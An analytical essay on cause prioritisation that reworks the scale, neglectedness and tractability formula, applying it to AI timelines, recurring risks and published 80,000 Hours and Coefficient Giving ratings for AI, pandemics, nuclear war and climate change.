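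One commenter on the essay pointed out that the three-factor formula still holds here, because set-up costs lower tractability. But it becomes awkward to use, and it fails in a completely new field, where R is zero. The same commenter suggested measuring neglectedness for an investment of a stated size instead of for one extra dollar. Suppose two new fields each need $2 million before they can do anything useful, and a donor has $3 million. Splitting the money equally achieves nothing in either field, while putting it all into one leaves $1 million for useful work. The value of the next dollar is zero in both fields at the start, so it doesn't help the donor decide how to divide the money.

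People disagree about how often whole problems behave this way. 80,000 Hours thinks returns might increase at very small scales, but is unsure because the first people in a field also learn whether it is promising. It thinks increasing returns are more common within organisations, where a fifth employee may add more than the fourth because staff can specialise and share fixed costs. Increasing returns within a charity are therefore weak evidence of increasing returns across its field. AI safety and biosecurity already have specialists and established organisations, so set-up costs matter more for new subfields than for either field as a whole.

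### Tasks with constant returns

If every dollar removes the same amount of a problem, as in his example of a pile of rubbish, Kwa recommends multiplying importance by *absolute tractability* (the share of the problem that one dollar solves) and leaving neglectedness out.

The usual per-doubling figure then depends on current spending. Suppose clearing the whole pile costs $1,000. Doubling spending from $10 clears another 1% of the pile, while doubling it from $400 clears another 40%, although the work is no easier. Assuming a fixed s would make the next dollar seem worth 40 times as much at $10 as at $400, when it is worth the same at both levels.

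One commenter objected that even rubbish removal has diminishing returns, since only so many trucks and people fit in a backyard. That limit matters only if the job is urgent. Similarly, the cost of a pandemic mask stockpile would probably be roughly proportional to the number of masks if governments bought them over ten years, but rise steeply if they wanted them all within a month.

According to the EA Forum's encyclopedia entry, MacAskill, Teruji Thomas and Aron Vallinder tried to cover all these cases with a more general framework in 2022. They replaced neglectedness with *leverage*, which describes how existing work on a problem affects the value of more work. Leverage can rise, fall or stay constant as a field grows, so the framework can handle constant and increasing returns. But an analyst has to estimate the shape of the returns curve, which the logarithmic assumption already specifies.

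### Doubling the budget before a deadline

If a solution has to exist by a certain date, only the work done before that date counts. Let K be the resources a field has accumulated so far, r its yearly spending, and T the number of years left. At the current rate, the total at the deadline will be K + rT. If yearly spending doubles from today, the total will be K + 2rT. The number of doublings of the final total is therefore

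log₂((K + 2rT) / (K + rT))

Suppose the field has accumulated five years' worth of current spending, so K = 5r. With three years left, doubling the yearly budget raises the final total from 8r to 11r, which is 0.46 of a doubling. With 20 years left, it raises the total from 25r to 45r, or 0.85 of a doubling. If a full doubling of the total would solve 10% of the problem, doubling the yearly budget would solve 4.6% with three years left and 8.5% with 20.

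An early deadline makes the next dollar more valuable, although the smaller gain from doubling the budget can make it look like a reason to work on something else. Doubling costs an extra 3r in the short case and an extra 20r in the long case, so the longer programme achieves less than twice as much for nearly seven times the money. The value of the next dollar is proportional to 1/(K + rT), which makes it about three times as high with three years left as with 20. Dividing the 4.6% and the 8.5% by yearly spending alone reverses the ranking, because the larger budget has to be paid every year.

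Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, used the same 1/x rule, where x is all the work done on a problem before the solution is needed. He compared safety work for scenarios where human-level AI arrived within 20 years with work for scenarios where it arrived 20 to 70 years away, using rough estimates from researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. In the median estimates, early arrival was 0.22 times as likely as late arrival, current work was 1.5 times as relevant to it, and the total work before the deadline was a tenth as large. Together, these make an extra unit of work about 3.3 times as valuable when aimed at early arrival (0.22 × 1.5 × 10).

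The result depends on the assumption that work today doesn't affect how much people do later. In Cotton-Barratt's other model, total work grows exponentially, and a 1% boost today keeps the total 1% higher permanently. With logarithmic returns, that 1% is worth the same whenever the deadline falls, so T drops out. The comparison then depends only on the relative likelihood of the two scenarios and the amount of past work on each, and late arrival had received three times as much. On the same estimates, work aimed at late arrival was about one and a half times as valuable. He thought the truth was somewhere between the two models, and noted that swapping one researcher's estimates for another's could reverse the conclusion.

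### How soon AI might arrive

Forecasts of advanced AI vary widely, partly because they refer to different events. The philosopher Toby Ord collected several in Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026). The table applies the deadline formula to each, counting years from 2026 and keeping K = 5r. The date for Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, is the later of the two years he named in January 2025. The other dates are medians.

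| Forecaster | What the forecast is about | Year | Doublings of the final total from doubling the yearly budget | Value of the next dollar (2045 = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei | AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things | 2027 | 0.22 | 4.0 |
| Daniel Kokotajlo, co-author of the scenario *AI 2027* | AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | 2030 | 0.53 | 2.7 |
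| Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster | AI that learns any white-collar job as easily and quickly as a human | 2032 | 0.63 | 2.2 |
| Toby Ord | AI that could take over the world if misaligned, and that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress | 2038 | 0.77 | 1.4 |
| Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research group Epoch AI | Full automation of remote work | 2045 | 0.84 | 1.0 |

Moving from the earliest date to the latest changes the effect of doubling the budget almost fourfold, and changes the value of the next dollar by the same factor in the opposite direction. Both changes are small compared with the hundredfold range in tractability that Kwa considers normal. The dates are not strictly comparable, since an AI could match experts at most cognitive tasks some years before it transformed the economy. The deadline for safety work is the last moment when it can still help. Ord chose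 his threshold with this in mind, because events after it would probably disrupt any plan that had not yet produced results.

Medians also leave out how widely each forecast is spread. Kokotajlo's 80% interval runs from 2027 to some time after 2050, and Ord's from three years to a hundred. Ord's essay for Forethought reports that Kokotajlo's distribution gives a 28% chance of arrival during the current US presidential term, 35% during the next, 13% during the one after that and 24% later. If typical deadlines for those periods are 1.5, 5, 9 and 20 years, doubling the yearly budget yields an average of 0.59 of a doubling, close to the figure for his median. The spread matters more for the value of the next dollar. The current term has 28% of the probability but accounts for about 44% of that dollar's expected value, assuming that the risk and the tractability are the same in every period.

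This is a numerical version of Ord's argument for hedging, that people should put somewhat more effort into preparing for early arrival than its probability alone would justify. He thinks governments and academics do too little of this, while people who already work on AI risk may do too much and neglect projects that need five years or more. Wiblin reported in *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (August 2026) that Ord thought transformative AI was probably a decade away. The formula gives 0.74 of a doubling for that timeline.

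These numbers also depend on K. If a field had accumulated nothing, doubling its yearly budget would double the final total regardless of the deadline. The more it has already accumulated, the less a doubled budget proportionally adds to the total within a few years. The formula also assumes that yearly spending would otherwise stay constant. A field whose spending had always grown at a continuous rate of 20% a year would have accumulated exactly 5r. If that growth continued, doubling the budget throughout would yield 0.54 of a doubling of the final total with three years left and 0.99 with 20 years left.

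### Risks that return every year

Nuclear war has no comparable date. It could happen in any year, and surviving one year doesn't end the danger. *Timing of existential risk mitigation* gives asteroid impacts as an example of a risk spread roughly evenly over time.

For a recurring risk, each year has its own deadline. If work accumulates, as research and lasting agreements might, the effect of a larger budget is the deadline formula averaged over every year of the period. With K = 5r and a small, constant risk each year, doubling the budget for 20 years yields an average of 0.68 of a doubling, compared with 0.85 for a single danger in year 20. The average is lower because little extra work has accumulated in the early years.

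Other protection has to be renewed constantly. If the people who maintain a crisis hotline stopped work, their past efforts would soon provide little protection. Doubling the yearly budget for this kind of work counts as a full doubling from the first year, whatever the value of K. Nuclear security probably involves both sorts of work, so anyone who gives an estimate "per doubling" should state which sort it covers.

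Estimates of how much a recurring risk can be reduced should also state the period they cover. *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (Thorstad, 2023) lists focusing on cumulative risk instead of the risk in each period as one of the three mistakes. Suppose a catastrophe has a 1% chance of happening each year, which adds up to 39% over 50 years. Removing a tenth of the risk for one year lowers the 50-year total by about 0.06 percentage points. Removing a tenth of the cumulative risk would lower it by 3.9 points, roughly 65 times as much, but would require protection for the full 50 years.

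### Which work to do early

The deadline formula treats a year of work as equally useful whenever people do it. Ord had argued against this in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (July 2014). He began with what he called nearsightedness, meaning that the further away a danger is, the harder it is to see what would help. Someone who spends a decade on AI safety may discover that the real danger lay elsewhere, or that other researchers would have done the same work anyway. He thought it quite plausible that specific research done early has less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later.

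Other kinds of work are more useful when done early. Steering a field in a better direction does more good before it has gone far in the wrong one. People who train early can use their skills for more of their careers. Recruits can bring in more recruits, and Ord thought that an hour of early movement building could very well produce a hundred hours of later work. He concluded that people should spend the following decade mainly on direction, skills and growth, and leave most of the specific research until later. In surveys at the time, experts gave a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI by 2040 or 2050.

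That decade has passed, and forecasts now put transformative AI closer. Ord's reasons for waiting are weaker when the danger is nearer and easier to see, and recruits have less time to do enough work to justify the effort of finding them. He now estimates that if someone's best option takes five to ten years to produce results, it will remain the best about half the time after they allow for AI arriving first. He gives transformative AI about a one in five chance of arriving within five years, so a book that needs five years to have an effect keeps about 80% of its expected value. But he also expects AI safety to be more neglected now than later, which raises the value of direct work today. According to Wiblin, Ord favours a balanced portfolio and rejects blanket advice to choose only projects that produce results quickly.

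Ord also considered work that people must do in sequence, which he called *serial depth*. Builders can't start the tenth storey of a skyscraper before they finish the ninth, and some research may be similar. He was least certain of this factor, and the business examples he knew of spanned a couple of years at most.

The formula can fail when work has stages that must be done in sequence. Suppose a safety method needs five such stages, each taking at least a year. With three years left, no increase in the budget will finish it, so its tractability is zero, even though the formula gives 0.46 of a doubling. With six years left, the method can still be finished if work starts a year late, but not if it starts two years late. Money spent early can therefore be worth far more than the same amount spent later.

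### Abundant automated research

AI systems may do much of the research on AI safety shortly before the deadline. Ord partly anticipated this in a 2014 essay, where he wrote that early work might be wasted because later tools would make the same work easier.

Cotton-Barratt (2015) doesn't discuss automated researchers, but his 1/x rule extends to them because x includes all useful work done before the deadline. If K = 5r and four years remain, doubling the human budget raises x by 0.53 of a doubling. If automated researchers also contribute the equivalent of 100 years of current human effort in the final months, doubling the human budget raises x from 109r to 113r, which is only 0.05 of a doubling. On these assumptions, abundant automated labour makes direct human work about ten times less effective.

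The same abundance makes it more valuable to prepare for that labour. If people could use the extra 4r to make the automated researchers 10% more productive, perhaps by choosing better questions for them or building better ways to check their answers, the total would rise by 10r, or 0.13 of a doubling. Any improvement above 4% would add more than spending the money on ordinary research. This is Ord's argument for setting a course early, applied to a case where machines supply the later labour.

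Human effort could also be more valuable when work has to be done in sequence. A million automated researchers can't shorten an experiment that has to run for two years, or get people to trust a new institution overnight. If people complete these slow stages beforehand, the automated researchers can start on the next ones. Otherwise, much of the automated labour may come too late.

The automated help may also arrive too late or not go to safety. With even odds that the 100 years' worth of automated work appears, doubling the human budget yields 0.29 of a doubling on average, more than half of what it yields with no automated help. Companies could use automated researchers mainly to make AI more capable, which would bring the deadline forward. If the four years shrank to two and no automated safety work appeared, doubling the budget would yield only 0.36 of a doubling, though each extra dollar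 would be worth about 29% more.

Wiblin reports Ord's view that AI's ability to drive its own improvement depends largely on whether progress requires incremental work or rare creative ideas. Current models may manage steady, incremental improvement, but they haven't yet shown they can produce ideas on the scale of connectionism, the approach behind neural networks. If safety research divides the same way, human work on new ideas will keep much more of its value once automated researchers are plentiful than human work on incremental improvements, which will lose most of it.

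## How the boundaries of a problem change its tractability

A per-doubling figure depends on which harms belong to the problem and whose work counts as effort against it, and people often leave both choices unstated. Suppose 1,000 extra researchers would remove 1% of the total risk from AI, however the problem is defined. If 1,000 people work on that risk now, the recruits double the workforce and s is 1%. If a broader definition of relevant work puts the current workforce at 10,000, the recruits add only 0.14 of a doubling, so s is about 7%. The problem could also be defined as a single danger that makes up a tenth of the total risk. If 1,000 people work on that danger and all the benefit falls on it, the recruits double the workforce and remove 10% of the danger, so s is 10%.

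### What an approach can ever solve

Unlimited money for technical alignment research probably wouldn't eliminate the risk from rogue AI, because somebody could still build a dangerous system without using the results. Yet people often rate approaches such as vaccines or alignment research as though each could solve the whole problem.

The earlier formula, s = 0.30 p / n, allows for this limit if p is the share of the problem that the approach could solve. Suppose the risk is 10 percentage points, alignment research could remove at most 40% of it, and each doubling would solve 10% of that accessible part. Then s is 4%, and a doubling removes 0.4 percentage points. An analyst could instead define the problem as the accessible 4 points, with s at 10%, and get the same answer. But multiplying the full 10 points by 10% would wrongly give 1 percentage point, 2.5 times the correct figure.

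Rating problems instead of approaches doesn't avoid this limit, because the money still has to go to a particular kind of work. For example, deciding how to share out the resources of other galaxies is a huge problem that almost nobody works on. It may be solvable in principle, but people today may have no way of predictably affecting more than a tiny part of it. In that case, both p and s are close to zero.

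### Enlarging a problem on paper

Kwa's argument that the tractability of most problems falls within a hundredfold range can make a problem look better merely because someone has widened its definition. The trick has a name, the *cause-stuffing pump*, and works like this:

1. Start with a modest project. Say that the problem is to vaccinate 100 people, and that doubling the budget would reach 10 of them, so s is 10%.
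2. Add a much larger neglected problem nearby, such as 100,000 unvaccinated people in a war zone whom nobody is trying to reach. Scale rises about 1,000-fold, and current spending stays the same.
3. Assume that tractability can't have fallen by more than a factor of 100, which puts s at 0.1% or above.

The formula now predicts that doubling the budget will vaccinate at least 100 people (0.1% of 100,100). But the money goes to the same clinic as before and still vaccinates only 10. The true s for the enlarged problem is 0.01%, a thousandfold drop, and the apparent tenfold gain comes entirely from assuming that s cannot fall that far.

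People can inflate a problem's scale unintentionally when they define it. "Preparing for an intelligence explosion", a period in which AI rapidly speeds up its own development, sounds like one problem, but success might naturally include a fair division of resources beyond Earth. Including that goal adds enormous scale whether or not anyone has a plan for achieving it. Even a small chance of success could be worth a great deal, but an advocate who argues this has to estimate the chance. The hundredfold range can't provide that estimate because Kwa's premise may not hold for such a problem.

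The tractability of a broad problem also depends on where the extra money would go. Suppose two equally important problems have equal budgets. Doubling the first budget would solve 10% of the first problem (s = 10%), while no amount of money would affect the second. If the combined budget is doubled and the new money is split evenly, it solves 5% of the pair. If all the new money goes to the first problem, that problem's budget triples and about 8% of the pair is solved. Anyone who knows that the first problem will get all the money may as well assess it on its own.

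A wide boundary makes sense when some work helps with many parts of a problem. Someone who surveys all the dangers of an intelligence explosion might find a policy that reduces several of them and that specialists in a single danger would miss. Even then, assessing that work separately is clearer than crediting it with the value of solving the whole problem.

Narrow boundaries can mislead too. Suppose it costs the same to help any poor person, and somebody defines a problem as helping one particular poor person who receives no aid. Nobody works on this problem, so it looks infinitely neglected, although spending money on that person does no more good than spending it on another poor person.

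### A wide problem with a narrow count of effort

An assessor can easily define a problem broadly when measuring its scale but narrowly when counting the effort spent on it. Someone assessing "improving institutional decision-making" might consider how much good wiser choices by governments and large companies would do, then count only the people who use that phrase to describe their jobs. Auditors, courts, journalists and management trainers may also improve decisions, and some of them have already taken the easiest opportunities.

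The analyst can count all that work in R, reduce scale to what the self-described specialists could affect, or lower s. Any one of these corrections is enough, but making two in full would count the same limitation twice.

Leaving out past or future work has a similar effect. Work from past decades may have used up the best opportunities, and future spending may arrive before a danger does. Comparisons based on one year or one country can also mislead, for instance if Americans care much more about one of the two problems than people elsewhere do.

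A problem that receives a lot of effort overall can also contain a neglected part. *Against neglectedness*, an essay by Cooper criticising the 80,000 Hours method, counted 76 British animal charities on a Wikipedia list and found only four that seemed to focus on factory farming. Including the other 72 would make work on factory farming look far more crowded than it is. *There can be highly neglected solutions to less-neglected problems* makes the general point in its title. For nuclear war, an analyst might treat limiting the harm from a nuclear winter as a separate problem, and count only the harm and the work that belong to it.

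### Two counts of people working on AI risk

In 2026, 80,000 Hours' *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)* estimated that "probably around 1,000" people were researching AI alignment and control (safeguards that would prevent disaster even if an AI system were misaligned). The estimate is based on a 2025 count of about 600 technical and 500 non-technical full-time AI safety researchers. If the non-technical researchers don't work on alignment or control, the figure is closer to 600.

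In the same year, 80,000 Hours wrote in its list of pressing problems that "less than 10,000 people" worldwide were working to reduce the risks from AI, but cited no source. The number is an upper limit and covers a wider set of risks, since the passage is about several enormous problems that advanced AI might cause. 80,000 Hours' *Updates to our list of the world’s most pressing problems* describes how the organisation had broadened its coverage of AI to include AI-enabled power grabs and a group of newer challenges.

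Both numbers can be correct, but they aren't interchangeable. An older estimate, from Hilton (2023), *How many people are working (directly) on reducing existential risk from AI?*, uses another definition and counts the equivalent of 400 full-time workers. Comparing that figure with the ceiling of 10,000 would suggest 25-fold growth in three years, but much of the difference could come from who was included.

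To see how much the choice matters, suppose AI poses a total risk of 10 percentage points, half of it from loss of control, and hold s at 5%:

| Problem | People counted | Average risk removed by each extra worker, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| All AI risk (10 points) | 1,000 | 0.0005 |
| All AI risk (10 points) | 10,000 | 0.00005 |
| Loss of control only (5 points) | 1,000 | 0.00025 |

Using the smaller count instead of the larger one makes an extra worker look ten times as valuable, which adds two points to a problem's score on the 80,000 Hours scale. The difference is at most tenfold, because the larger count, 10,000, is an upper limit. If the wider field has 3,000 people, the difference is threefold.

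The first row combines the scale of all AI risk with a count of people who mostly study one part of it. This combination is correct only if nobody else's work reduces the risk. If the other 9,000 people are just as useful, adding 1,000 workers to the whole field is 0.14 of a doubling and removes about 0.7% of the risk. In that case, keeping the smaller count requires reducing s from 5% to 0.7%. The third row is consistent if the 1,000 people are the only ones reducing the danger of losing control and s is 5% for that danger.

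### Commercial spending and climate change

The same adjustment applies to the 80,000 Hours rule that R includes only direct effort. Let D be direct spending and I indirect spending, and let w be the usefulness of an indirect dollar compared with a direct one. If a doubling of all useful effort would solve a share s_all of the problem, doubling only the direct part solves

s_direct = s_all × log₂((2D + wI) / (D + wI))

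Climate change is where this matters most, because companies and investors spend so much on clean energy. 80,000 Hours puts all climate finance at about $1.6 trillion a year, but uses $100 billion in a chart comparing problems, because the chart covers only government and grant funding. Treat the $100 billion as direct effort and the other $1.5 trillion as indirect, and suppose that doubling all useful effort would solve 10% of the problem:

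| Usefulness of an indirect dollar (w) | Share solved by doubling direct spending | Overstatement of the next dollar's value if s stays at 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | None |
| 0.1 | 4.9% | 2.5 times |
| 1 | 0.9% | 16 times |

The right w is hard to judge. A solar farm built for profit cuts emissions as much as an identical one built with a grant, which suggests w is near 1 for that kind of spending. But advocacy or early research might do much more per dollar than another solar farm, which would make w small. The split is also rough, since some government money may go to projects with other purposes.

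Under this rule, climate change may therefore have a low s only because direct spending is a small part of the total, so a low s doesn't show that cutting emissions is difficult. AI raises the same issue. Some people, often employees of AI companies, expect developers to solve the safety problems as a normal part of building their systems. If they are right, commercial engineering is a large source of indirect effort, and doubling the number of dedicated safety workers would solve a smaller share of the problem than one would expect from the size of their field.

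Comparisons between problems also need the same kind of spending on both sides. On its list, 80,000 Hours says that work to prevent engineered pandemics receives $1–2 billion a year, 1/500th of what climate change receives. The figures in its career guide give much smaller ratios when each row uses a similar definition:

| Spending counted | Climate change | Pandemics | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadest total | $1.6 trillion | $130 billion | 12 |
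| Rough totals in the guide's chart | $100 billion | $10 billion | 10 |
| Philanthropy | $6–10 billion | $1 billion | 6–10 |

A ratio of 500 implies $500 billion to $1 trillion for climate change, which must include much commercial finance, while the pandemic figure leaves out most spending on disease outbreaks. The pandemic figure is narrow because, 80,000 Hours says, most of the $130 billion pays for things like vaccines against known diseases, which wouldn't help against a new engineered one. It cites an estimate by the biosecurity researcher Greg Lewis that spending weighted by relevance comes to $1–10 billion, and thinks that under $100 million goes to the most effective work. But climate finance needs the same weighting before the two figures can be compared.

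### Dropping the ratio

Some analysts would rather not estimate s at all. A donor wants to know how much good the next dollar will do (its *marginal cost-effectiveness*). If the donor can estimate that directly, they don't need to measure the whole problem, count everyone working on it or assume diminishing returns.

Jason Matheny estimated that a $20 billion system to find and deflect asteroids would do as much good as saving lives at $2.50 each. The economist Lant Pritchett compared research on economic growth with an anti-poverty programme that returned about $1.70 for every dollar. He put the cost of all the world's economists over 50 years at $300 billion, and the extra output from China's change of economic strategy at $14 trillion. If economists had made that change 4 percentage points more likely, their work would have returned about $1.90 per dollar. This comparison doesn't depend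 on how neglected economics is, or on the total value of solving "economic growth", which may have no upper limit.

Cooper objects to the ratio itself. Because the factors cancel to leave good done per dollar, their actual values don't affect the result. Multiplying and dividing by any unrelated quantity would give the same answer. The percentage increase in resources also depends on what other people gave. A $100 gift to a charity that has received $100,000 increases its funding by 0.1%, while a $200 gift to one that has received $1 million increases its funding by only 0.02%. Cooper would use each field's history to estimate how quickly its returns diminish, then work out what the next contribution adds.

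These points are correct as algebra, but the factors may still be useful. One commenter replied that the factors are meant to cancel, because the formula breaks a quantity that people can't measure into parts that are easier to predict and compare. Another, commenting on the case for direct estimates, said they would struggle to guess what $1,000 would achieve in technical AI safety. They felt somewhat more confident guessing how good it would be to solve the problem, how much of it a doubling of resources would solve and how much people already spend. A sceptic answered that both kinds of guess rely on the same judgement about how much money a solution would take.

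The sceptic is right that s is no easier to observe than the value of a dollar. But when the factors are separate, other people can check some of them. A reader can find out who is in the count of 1,000 AI researchers, and can object if the scale refers to a different problem. This kind of mistake is harder to find in a single cost-effectiveness figure unless the author explains every step.

Using separate factors also adds sources of error. If scale, s and R could each be wrong by a factor of three, and the errors are independent, the typical error in the product is a factor of about seven. If all three errors favour the same conclusion, the product is off by a factor of 27. An enthusiast who defines a problem broadly, counts only close colleagues and expects good results from more money will make all three errors in the same direction.

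A good direct estimate accounts for what others would do anyway. The value of an asteroid-detection system depends on whether governments would have built one anyway, and the value of another researcher depends on whether someone else would have made the same discovery. Neglectedness therefore still matters, even if nobody scores it separately.

For narrow problems with known interventions, direct estimates are usually better. A charity that distributes bed nets can count the nets, the cases of malaria prevented and the cost, and its donors don't need to know how much of the world's malaria doubling the resources would solve. The three factors are still useful for quickly comparing two similar, well-defined problems, such as malaria and diabetes, before anyone has examined particular programmes.

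Neither method is reliable on its own for a field as broad as AI risk. Nobody can observe how much risk a safety grant removes, and s for the whole field is mostly a summary of opinion. Analysts can do better by dividing the field into pieces small enough to say what a doubling would fund, such as 20 more people testing whether AI systems can deceive their developers. They can then ask what those people would find, who would act on it and what would have happened otherwise. If the results disagree sharply with the three-factor estimate for the whole field, one of the first things to check is whether the estimates use the same boundaries.

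The choice of method may also matter less in practice than critics fear. Replying to a comment on *Against neglectedness*, someone from 80,000 Hours said the complications probably narrowed the gap between AI safety and climate change but didn't reverse their ranking. They added that the organisation's overall judgement already put the two problems closer together than simply multiplying the factors would.

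## Published ratings for AI, pandemics, nuclear war and climate

In 2017, Robert Wiblin estimated in 80,000 Hours' profile of AI risk that doubling the effort would reduce the existing risk by around 1%. This reduction is the quantity s. The profile also gives a spending figure and names most of the people he consulted, and readers can still check the basis for his estimate in American Security Today's reprint. 80,000 Hours has since moved away from numerical scores and now describes tractability with phrases such as "somewhat tractable". Its rubric converts only scores into percentages, so readers can't convert these phrases into values of s.

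### The 1% estimate for AI

The profile rated AI on all three factors:

| Factor | Score | Estimate behind the score |
|---|---|---|
| Scale | 15 out of 16 | A 1–10% chance of a serious catastrophe caused by AI within 100 years |
| Neglectedness | 8 out of 12 | $10 million a year |
| Solvability | 4 out of 8 | A doubling of effort would reduce the existing risk by around 1% |

The scores add up to 27. A scale score of 15 is halfway between 14 (a risk of 1%) and 16 (10%), so it means a risk of about 3.2%. Doubling the effort would remove 1% of that risk, or 0.032 percentage points. This would cost $10 million, so each million dollars would remove 0.0032 points. A neglectedness score of 8 also corresponds to 100 full-time workers, which fits Wiblin's count of fewer than 100. On that basis, each extra worker would remove about 0.00032 points.

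The total is affected by a mismatch between the rubric, which measures scale by the risk of extinction, and the 1–10% estimate, which refers to "a serious catastrophe". If only one in ten such catastrophes led to extinction, the scale score should be 13, and each extra worker would reduce the risk of extinction only a tenth as much.

The 1% figure is also imprecise because the profile scores solvability in whole points. One point is a factor of about 3.2, so a score of 4 could mean anything from roughly 0.6% to 1.8%.

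An effect this small would be very hard to observe. Wiblin put spending on AI safety at $3 million in 2015 and $9 million in 2017, which is about 1.6 doublings. At 1% per doubling, the extra money would have removed 1.6% of the risk, lowering it from 3.2% to about 3.15%. Someone whose estimate of the risk ranges from 1% to 10% can't detect a change of that size.

### What the estimate rests on

80,000 Hours considers solvability typically the hardest of the three factors to score, because it requires people to predict the future. In a field with a track record, such as global health, they can look at how much good existing programmes do per dollar. Where progress needs new techniques, 80,000 Hours usually relies on judgement calls, ideally supported by a survey of experts. It suggests asking four questions:

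- Does rigorous evidence support any cost-effective way of making progress?
- Could people cheaply test a promising but unproven idea?
- Does theory, or success in a related area, suggest that progress is possible?
- Could some unlikely idea solve a very large part of the problem?

The rater then weighs how much each of the best available ideas could achieve against how likely it is to work, starting from the assumption that it probably won't be very effective.

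Reducing the risk from AI needed new techniques, so its score was a judgement call. Wiblin and his colleagues spoke to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, the donor and Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, the machine learning researcher Jan Leike, the policy researcher Miles Brundage, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the grant adviser Daniel Dewey, an unnamed professor of computer science and several others. 80,000 Hours called the profile "medium-depth", meaning that its staff had interviewed at least five experts and investigated at least one key uncertainty thoroughly. But the profile presents the 1% only as what "we think", without attributing it to any of these people or showing a calculation.

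It does give reasons for expecting progress. Researchers' understanding of how intelligent systems could go wrong had improved greatly in the previous few years. Little had been published on strategic questions, such as arms races and the open sharing of research, so a single paper could be a large contribution. Even if useful research was not yet possible, people could build a community ready to do it once it was.

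Wiblin also expected "quite rapid progress early on", because few people had worked on the problem and the easiest discoveries were still available. This is an argument about neglectedness, which the formula already counts through 1/R, so it shouldn't raise s as well. His expectation also seems to conflict with the score, since 80,000 Hours had used 1% per doubling that year as its example of slow progress. The two are compatible if "rapid" means progress per dollar, because doubling a $10 million field costs so little that even 1% per doubling is a lot of progress for the money.

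Wiblin also wrote in the profile that humanity could probably overcome the technical challenge if it put in the effort, which is harder to reconcile with 1%. "Probably" implies a chance above one half. With four orders of magnitude of uncertainty about the work required, the formula for problems of unknown difficulty then gives at least 3.8% per doubling, which would score about 5 instead of 4. Perhaps he thought solving the technical problem would remove only part of the risk, or that the uncertainty was much wider. The gap is only about one point, well within the range 80,000 Hours considers a close call.

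He was also cautious because nobody knew how hard the problem was, and the solution might require insights that come one after another. He thought work on strategy could easily do more harm than good, for instance by persuading governments that AI would give them an advantage over their rivals and so encouraging an arms race. In summary, he wrote that progress "may be fast, or slow".

The profile also does not specify which resource has to double. The spending figure is in dollars, but Wiblin described a surplus of funding and a shortage of researchers. In that case, doubling the money without adding researchers would achieve much less than doubling the number of good researchers. The 1% presumably refers to an increase in both.

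### From numbers to words

By 2022 a verbal rating had replaced the percentage. In *Preventing an AI-related catastrophe*, Hilton (2022) called the problem "moderately tractable, though we're highly uncertain". He wrote that preventing a catastrophe seemed hard, but that the field was very young and offered many avenues for research. He added that people's assessments of tractability varied enormously. The profile mainly represented his own views, although two senior colleagues broadly agreed with its conclusions.

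Hilton still gave numbers for the other two factors, putting the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI at around 10% within 100 years, spending in 2020 at around $50 million and the workforce at around 300. If doubling spending still removed 1% of the risk, the figure used in 2017, another $50 million would lower the risk by 0.1 percentage points, or 0.002 points per million dollars, compared with 0.0032 in 2017. On the 80,000 Hours scale, the total would be about 26.6 instead of 27. Spending had grown fivefold, but the higher risk estimate offset most of the resulting drop in neglectedness.

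None of these inputs is precise. Hilton's 90% interval for the workforce ran from about 100 to about 1,500 people, a range of more than two points on the neglectedness scale. When a reader asked why a leading priority of the effective altruism movement still had only 300 people after most of a decade, Hilton mentioned a shortage of mentors, since the field had barely existed ten years earlier and had few senior people to train newcomers. That shortage also matters for tractability, because if newcomers need experienced researchers to guide them, doubling the workforce in one year would probably achieve less than doubling it over five.

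For nuclear war, the first explanation concerned crowding. In *Why and how to work on nuclear security* (2016), which announced its original profile, 80,000 Hours noted that governments, intergovernmental bodies and think tanks already took a great interest in the subject, which made it harder for one more person to influence the outcome. Most of the opportunities seemed to be in the military, the foreign policy establishment or the think tanks that advise them. Crowding lowers the value of an extra worker, but that effect belongs to neglectedness and is little guide to what doubling the whole effort would achieve.

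The current profile, 80,000 Hours' *Nuclear weapons*, rates progress as "somewhat tractable" because people could aim for a variety of intermediate goals. It also warns of a real risk of causing harm. To estimate how likely a nuclear war is, the profile tabulates eight surveys, forecasts and studies, whose annual probabilities run from 0.28% to 2.21% for various definitions of nuclear war or attack. But its summary of tractability has no table or percentage.

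The same percentage reduction in risk could mean very different benefits, depending on which risk is measured. 80,000 Hours puts the chance of a nuclear war in the next 100 years at 20–50% and the existential risk from one at around 0.01%. If doubling the effort removed 1% of each, the chance of a nuclear war would fall by 0.2 to 0.5 percentage points and the existential risk by 0.0001 percentage points. A donor who wants to prevent any nuclear war and one who cares only about human extinction could agree on the percentage reduction and still value the work very differently.

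Alongside the rating, 80,000 Hours estimates total spending on nuclear security at around $1 billion a year after adjusting for quality, and philanthropic spending at only around $30 million. If the smaller sum is part of the larger one and all the dollars are equally useful, doubling philanthropic spending is just 0.04 of a doubling of the total. However, 80,000 Hours guesses that philanthropists can find neglected, high-impact opportunities, which would make their dollars more useful than average. Anyone who calls nuclear security somewhat tractable should therefore specify which budget would double.

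80,000 Hours ranks pandemics above climate change mainly for their neglectedness and scale, not their tractability. Its 2026 guide describes engineered pandemics as far more neglected than climate change and potentially more destructive. Either claim could be true whether doubling the work on pandemics would remove 10% of the risk or 0.1%.

### Coefficient Giving's ratings

Coefficient Giving, then Open Philanthropy, compared a longer list of global catastrophic risks in about 2015. Staff gave each risk an informal danger level and then judged how good the remaining opportunities were for philanthropists to reduce it. Their ratings appear here beside 80,000 Hours' judgements and spending figures:

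| Risk | 80,000 Hours on progress or tractability | Resources according to 80,000 Hours | Coefficient Giving: danger | Coefficient Giving: opportunities for philanthropists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 1% per doubling (2017); "moderately tractable" (2022) | $10 million a year (2017); $50 million (2020) | High | Highly uncertain |
| Pandemics | Biosecurity is already a well-developed field (2024) | $1–2 billion a year for engineered pandemics | High | Relatively strong |
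| Nuclear war | "Somewhat tractable" | $1 billion a year, with $30 million from philanthropy | Medium-high | Not many suitable ones left |
| Climate change | Substantial progress, likely to continue (2024) | $1.265 trillion a year (2024) | Medium-high, leaving out geoengineering | Not many suitable ones left |

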